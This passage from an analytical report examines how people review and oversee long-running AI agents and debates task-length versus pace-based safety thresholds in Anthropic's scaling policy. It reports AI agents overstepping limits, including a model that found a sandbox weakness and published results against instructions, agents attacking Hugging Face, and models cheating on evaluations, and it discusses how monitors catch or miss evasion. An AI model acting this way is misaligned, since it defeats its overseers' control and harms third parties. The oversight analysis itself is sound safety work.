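The developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on reviews, equal to about 9% of the rest of a 40-hour week. At that rate, the single agent in the example would still need about 45 minutes of review an hour. Review time is probably a higher percentage of programming time, since developers also spend time in meetings and on other work that needs no code review.

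According to one of Google's first employees, the company introduced these reviews more to make developers write code that others could understand than to catch errors. Of the 44 developers who answered a survey about a recent change, only two said a reviewer's comments had found a bug. The reviewer could also usually ask a colleague why he had written something a certain way. Checking an agent's work for hidden failures may therefore take a larger share of the working time than Google's figures suggest.

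The delays matter even if the reviews themselves are short. In the four hours it typically takes to get a change through review at Google, the agent in the example could do work that would take a person 34 hours. If the agent builds on the change waiting for review, a rejection may mean discarding much of that work.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

Watching the agent as it works would avoid the delay, but people are poor at this kind of watching. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested how well radar operators noticed rare signals. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of drivers in partly automated cars, later research found that people miss more signals as time passes. Most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. Undemanding tasks make the decline more likely.

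If the same pattern holds for someone watching an agent, most of the decline would come well before the end of an hour. Short, active inspections might work better than a continuous watch. But the experiments measured how well people noticed rare signals, and reading code is more active, so the 15-minute figure is a reason for caution rather than a time limit for code reviews.

People also check less when they trust a system too much, which researchers call automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment the paper cites, people noticed more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators of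 extremely reliable systems who came to underestimate the chance of failure, and cites evidence that nobody can sustain attention effectively for hours.

For agents, this could cancel some of the benefit of higher success rates. Suppose an agent gets 50 results in 100 wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so five get through. A better agent gets only 10 wrong, but if the reviewer has begun to trust it and catches only half of those errors, five still get through. These numbers are invented, and a reviewer with more time for each suspicious result might do better.

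A reviewer who notices a failure must still find its cause and choose the right response. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who only supervise a system can struggle with both. Supervising many agents at once probably makes this worse. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, which reviews similar problems in medicine, reports that too many simultaneous tasks, fatigue and complexity all increase complacency.

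### What happened to review when output doubled

One software company offers an unusually detailed record of what happens when AI increases the amount of code to review. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone must accept before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

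By April 2026, the average active developer was making 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. More people were also contributing, so the total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
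| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human effort increased even though the shares fell. The share of pull requests that people commented on dropped from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people commented on about two-thirds more of them than before. The number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

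The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers also weren't especially likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and problems that make code harder to maintain. A high merge rate was also weak evidence of good code once the company had automated much of the review.

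After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time doesn't seem to come from repairs. But the changes the company labels as AI-written may be harder in ways He and colleagues could not measure.

The company may not be typical, because it had no spending limits on AI tools and many new projects, conditions that favour AI. Data from public projects also show many unreviewed changes, although the rates differ widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests by agents in popular public projects. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

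*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. Among those the study calls "fleet operators", the rate was already lower than other people's before agents were in use, at about 50% in early 2024, and it later fell below 30%.

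### How long agents run before a person steps in

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works after each instruction before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch, or turn, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed between autumn 2025 and early 2026. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened a little.

Anthropic compares the longest turns, which had reached about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It concludes that users give models less freedom than the models could handle, though it notes that the two figures are not directly comparable. At the speed in the worked example, an agent would finish a five-hour task in about 35 minutes. By that rough conversion, the longest turns were already about as long as METR's estimate implies, and the gap is in the ordinary turns, which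 are much shorter.

New users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

A higher interruption rate may plausibly reflect closer supervision, but it may also reflect more people approving actions in advance. They have to interrupt Claude Code to stop it, while someone who approves each action can refuse permission. Interruptions also aren't always corrections. People made 32% of them to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% because Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much.

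Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This saves the reviewer from guessing when to look, but only if the model detects its own uncertainty, so it would not have helped with the agent that misunderstood the order dates.

A later analysis by Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Directing an agent has become a large part of the job for many of them, although the figure doesn't show how much of that time they spend checking its work.

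#### Several agents per person

By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The agents' combined running time per researcher had grown from about 4 hours a day to about 46.

If all these agents worked at the speed in the example, they would do about 390 hours of human work per researcher each day, and checking it in a quarter of that time would take 97 hours. No researcher can do that in a day, so at least one of the assumptions must not hold at OpenAI. Agents that monitor a training run or wait for an experiment may run for hours while doing little that needs review. Researchers may also discard many results at a glance or leave them unread.

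To fit the review into four hours a day, a researcher could spend only about five minutes on each hour that an agent runs. That may be enough for a report on whether a training run is proceeding normally, but probably not for an hour of new code at the speed in the example.

### Incidents that took days or weeks to trace

Discovering what agents have done can take much longer than an hour, as two incidents in 2026 show. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. In the other incident, the access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, happened on 18 June but came to light only in August, at least six weeks later.

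At the speed in the worked example, an agent could spend nine days completing more than 40 tasks in a row that would each take a person a working week. Halving the length of the tasks would not shorten a delay like that. It would be more useful to record which agent took each action and to alert someone soon afterward.

Two serious incidents can't show how long detection usually takes. Developers probably stop many smaller problems within minutes and never report them publicly. The dates also mark when people identified the source, but the first signs of trouble may have appeared earlier, as they did at Hugging Face.

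On the day it traced the attack, OpenAI also described an episode that shows how little time there can be to undo a mistake. Its long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public competition that METR also used to test agents. The model was told to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and published them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries credited the method, including one by a model from Anthropic.

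### Ways to reduce the burden

No single response deals with both the volume of work and the risk of irreversible harm.

| Response | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | More waiting and more interruptions | Problems that appear only when the pieces come together |
| Approval only for irreversible actions | Sorting actions in advance | Harm from many reversible steps |
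| Checking a sample | Some work goes out unread | Rare mistakes |
| Automated monitoring of whole runs | Computing power and false alarms | Behaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Sandboxing | Less access to useful data and tools | Faulty results and weaknesses in the sandbox |

Google's experience supports smaller batches, but with a fast agent their main drawback is the wait for review. Suppose an agent does an hour's worth of human work in seven minutes, then waits an hour for a response. It works for only seven of every 67 minutes and produces slightly less than a person working without interruption. To avoid the delay, a company can let the agent continue, which risks building on a mistake, or give it unrelated work, which adds to the reviewer's queue.

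Requiring approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, would reduce interruptions much more. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 steps would ask for approval two or three times on average, although runs would vary a great deal. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and often could not see what happened outside its own system.

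It is hard to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. The speedrun episode shows that publishing a result isn't reversible just because someone can delete it. Editing the date rule in the order spreadsheet is easy to undo only until the accountant files a tax return based on it. A rule about irreversible actions works best if the person responsible considers who will rely on a result, and by when, as well as the action itself.

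Checking only a sample of the results reduces review time in proportion to the sample's size. If the reviewer in the worked example reads a random tenth of the results, she needs about 13 minutes an hour instead of more than two hours. She has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of ten faulty results, but only a 10% chance of seeing a single faulty one. Sampling therefore works well for estimating how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but poorly for preventing a rare disaster. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide beforehand which changes can go through without human review, and set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

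Many developers already use AI to guide their code reviews. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to choose which changes within a pull request deserved attention. Between 13% and 23% let AI write review comments without human involvement. AI guidance can save a reviewer time on unfamiliar code, but if she reads only what the AI points out, she may miss the same faults it does. Most respondents did check whether the AI's comments were valid.

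After the failures, OpenAI suspended internal use of its long-running model and added an automated monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor checks for signs that the model is evading a user's instruction or a safety restriction, and it can pause the work and alert the user. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity.

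This is encouraging, but OpenAI published no detection rate and judged severity itself. It built the tests from failures it already knew about, and the model did not necessarily repeat them in the replays. OpenAI also reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is useful evidence from real work, but it depends on the company noticing any evasion.

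A monitor also produces false alarms, and OpenAI has been adjusting its first, deliberately cautious version to interrupt less. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs but also stops 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 runs, of which roughly one would be real. A reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alarms may not check the next one carefully. Still, checking 11 alarms takes far less time than reading 1,000 runs.

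Sandboxing means running an agent in a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach. Unlike the other responses, it can prevent some harm even if no one notices a problem in time. An agent with a copy of the order data can't damage the company's real records, although someone still has to check the corrected program before using it. The limits hinder the work much more when the task requires live data or contact with customers.

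Long running times make it harder to know whether a sandbox is strong enough. OpenAI's model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published the speedrun result. Earlier models had given up on publishing it, so their failure to get out gave OpenAI little information about what a more persistent model could do.

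## Can a number of hours serve as a safety threshold?

A company or government could decide in advance that stronger precautions apply once models can complete tasks of a certain length. Anthropic adopted such a rule in October 2024, for tasks of two to eight hours. In February 2026, it introduced a threshold based on how fast AI improves, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

### Anthropic's checkpoint of two to eight hours

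The rule appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which the company adopted voluntarily to prevent its models from causing catastrophes. One danger it covers is that AI could speed up AI research so much that new risks appear before anyone has prepared for them. A model would cross the threshold for this danger if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically sped up the growth of effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more computing.

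Anthropic would first check whether a model could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on its own. If it could not, Anthropic would treat it as below the full threshold. If it could, it might still be well below the full threshold, so Anthropic would then test for that.

Reaching the checkpoint would not have required Anthropic to stop development. By then, the company aimed to have met, or nearly met, a security standard meant to keep non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also promised to report on its progress, describe the safeguards for the full threshold in more detail, and consider which other dangers needed thresholds.

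*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the 2024 rule was weaker than the one in the company's first policy, from 2023. The 2023 rule required stronger safeguards as soon as a model showed certain early signs of being able to copy itself and operate independently. The post calls the 2024 version "almost maximally flexible" because it fixed neither the tests nor the response in advance. Anthropic says it chose the 2023 trigger while it was still working out what the threats were, and later concluded that those abilities did not require the stronger safeguards.

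#### When models reached it

Anthropic's definition of the checkpoint doesn't include a success rate, so METR's results give several possible dates for when a model reached it. Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was the first Anthropic model in the table above with a 50% horizon of more than two hours. The confidence interval for its horizon on METR's first task set ran from just under two hours to more than 20, so it could have been below the checkpoint, within it or far above it.

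Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview was the first Anthropic model in the table to exceed two hours at that rate, and METR added it to its results page in May 2026, after Anthropic had changed its policy. "A wide range" of tasks might also include the work of an AI company's own researchers, and OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks of that kind in October 2026.

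Before any of these dates, Anthropic had done some of what it promised. In March 2025, it split the AI research threshold into two levels and gave more detail about the safeguards for each. Two months later, it said the danger at the first level generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within rather than from stolen weights. The security standard tied to the checkpoint was therefore a poor match for the danger the checkpoint was meant to warn of.

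### From hours to pace

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, based the threshold on the pace of AI progress. A model would cross it if Anthropic determined that the model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July.

The July wording is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains no task length in hours. The threshold is now met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and AI doing the research is plausibly a major reason.

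Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes the methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

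That last condition matters if progress from other sources slows down. AI might be making research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, while the overall pace stays the same because computing power is growing more slowly. In July, Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and acknowledges that this aim has been hard to turn into a workable test.

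Crossing the threshold doesn't trigger an automatic pause either. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of how its models behave. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, but says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

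The EU's main legal duty of human oversight doesn't depend on task length. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the overseer must be able to interrupt the system. The article sets no limit on how many hours an agent may work between checks. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

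### The case for a threshold in hours

A threshold in hours is easy to state, and people outside the company can help check it. METR publishes its method and results, so Fithian, Hamilton and ErnestScribbler could reanalyse them. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so they could not have rerun all the tests, but another evaluator with access to a released model can test it on similar tasks.

Anyone can also use the published trend to estimate when models will reach the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, the rate METR published the next month, the best models would reach two hours in September 2025 and eight hours in November 2026. If it doubled every four months, they would reach two hours in June 2025 and eight hours in February 2026.

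On METR's first task set, GPT-5 passed two hours in August 2025, between the dates the two forecasts had predicted. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, as the faster forecast predicted. A company using the slower forecast would have expected nine more months to prepare for the upper end of the checkpoint, so it makes sense to plan for the faster rate.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on TH1.1, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Going from one hour to eight would take about 11 months at the recent rate, or 23 months at the earlier one. The post also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing. A company can therefore use a forecast to estimate roughly when to have safeguards ready, but it would need to update the forecast with every new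 result.

### The case against it

A time horizon can be too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Suppose a rule required new safeguards at a 50% horizon of eight hours. On TH1.1, the upper limit of the uncertainty interval reached eight hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, but the estimate did not pass eight hours until Opus 4.6. The lower limit for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 18 minutes, so a company that waited for the whole interval to exceed eight hours would not yet have acted. A cautious rule would use the upper limit and accept some false alarms.

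The rule would also have to specify the task set and the scoring. With a limit of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below it if METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and well above it if METR left those runs out. Once the best models solve nearly all the longest tasks, evaluators can't tell whether a model is above a limit longer than those tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that companies can already raise a model's score by training it on the published topics. If crossing a threshold required expensive safeguards, companies would instead have reason to lower the score, for example by giving the model a poor scaffold during the test. An independent evaluator with its own scaffold and private tasks would make both harder.

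Some harm doesn't require a long task. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends partly on how much a model helps people with basic scientific training, and a model might give that help in a few answers. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems depends heavily on how much people rely on those systems and what the systems can access. An agent with access to a company's backups could delete them with a single command.

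The 2024 checkpoint had another weakness. A model that can't work alone for two hours can't replace a researcher, but it might still help researchers work much faster. Failing the test was therefore good evidence that a model hadn't met the first half of Anthropic's threshold, replacing a researcher, but weaker evidence that it hadn't met the second, dramatically accelerating research. METR's work inside the company suggests that this distinction matters in practice.

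### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already begun to look beyond the abilities of single models. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced regular assessments of how likely each AI company as a whole was to lose control of its systems. It planned to combine tests of the most advanced models with evidence from real use, forecasts and information requested from the companies.

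METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, addressed the narrower question of whether AI was speeding up the company's own progress. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and records of computing power, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

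The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. According to the passages thezvi quotes, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Because the interval includes 2, these scores can't show whether the pace had doubled.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. The same article reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

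Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The 2024 checkpoint could have missed this kind of acceleration. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

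#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data, and quotes METR's admission that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

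Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy.

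His safety argument has some merit, because a detailed account of what speeds up research could help competitors. For the same reason, a company may have the most reason to withhold the evidence that matters most for a pace threshold. METR is better placed than most outsiders to judge that evidence, and it takes no payment for its evaluations. But it depends on the company for access, and AI companies have let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

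### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which also read the private version of the report, disagreed with how the public version presented the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

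*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figure behind this disagreement, an acceleration of 1.97, which METR calculated from the numbers in the private report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. Cotra interpreted METR's later assessment to mean that Anthropic had crossed it by the time the assessment appeared.

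Anthropic changed its own position within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings for investors had to describe the risks. Zinner compares three versions:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
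| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models |

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms the date of the last filing and reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before. In the model's technical report, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress.

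Counting expected progress can keep a company from acting late, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it has been done. But the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them.

The effect of the determination is also unclear. The July policy requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but a determination based on future models doesn't obviously trigger that duty. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

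### What outsiders can check

| | Threshold in hours | Threshold in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Evaluators can test them directly | Their scores show only part of the trend |
| Unreleased models | Need the company's permission | Need the company's permission |
| Causes of progress | Not needed | Need internal records and judgment |
| Forecasts | Anyone can extend the published trend | Anthropic's forecasts are mostly secret |

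Unreleased models are a problem for both kinds of threshold. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, using the company's own index. METR's later figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer models that only Anthropic could use. A limit in hours that covered only released models would also miss the models most likely to be speeding up research.

Outsiders can roughly estimate the pace of progress from public figures. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, Anthropic distinguishes researchers' productivity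 from the pace of progress in its policy, because doubling productivity does not necessarily double the pace.

The pace of progress was also harder to predict than task length. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast an acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

Giving reviewers more access helps, but it doesn't make the company's argument sound. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that the staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were not detailed enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring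 for signs of acceleration.

A public limit in hours is therefore more useful for deciding when to look closely at a company than for deciding whether its models are safe. For example, a regulator could require access for outside reviewers once the upper end of the interval around a model's estimated time horizon passes a set length. The reviewers could then examine the pace of research, the models' access to important systems and the company's safeguards, none of which a time horizon measures.

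Such reviews would also have to be quick. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July just over 16 weeks later, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer ones.
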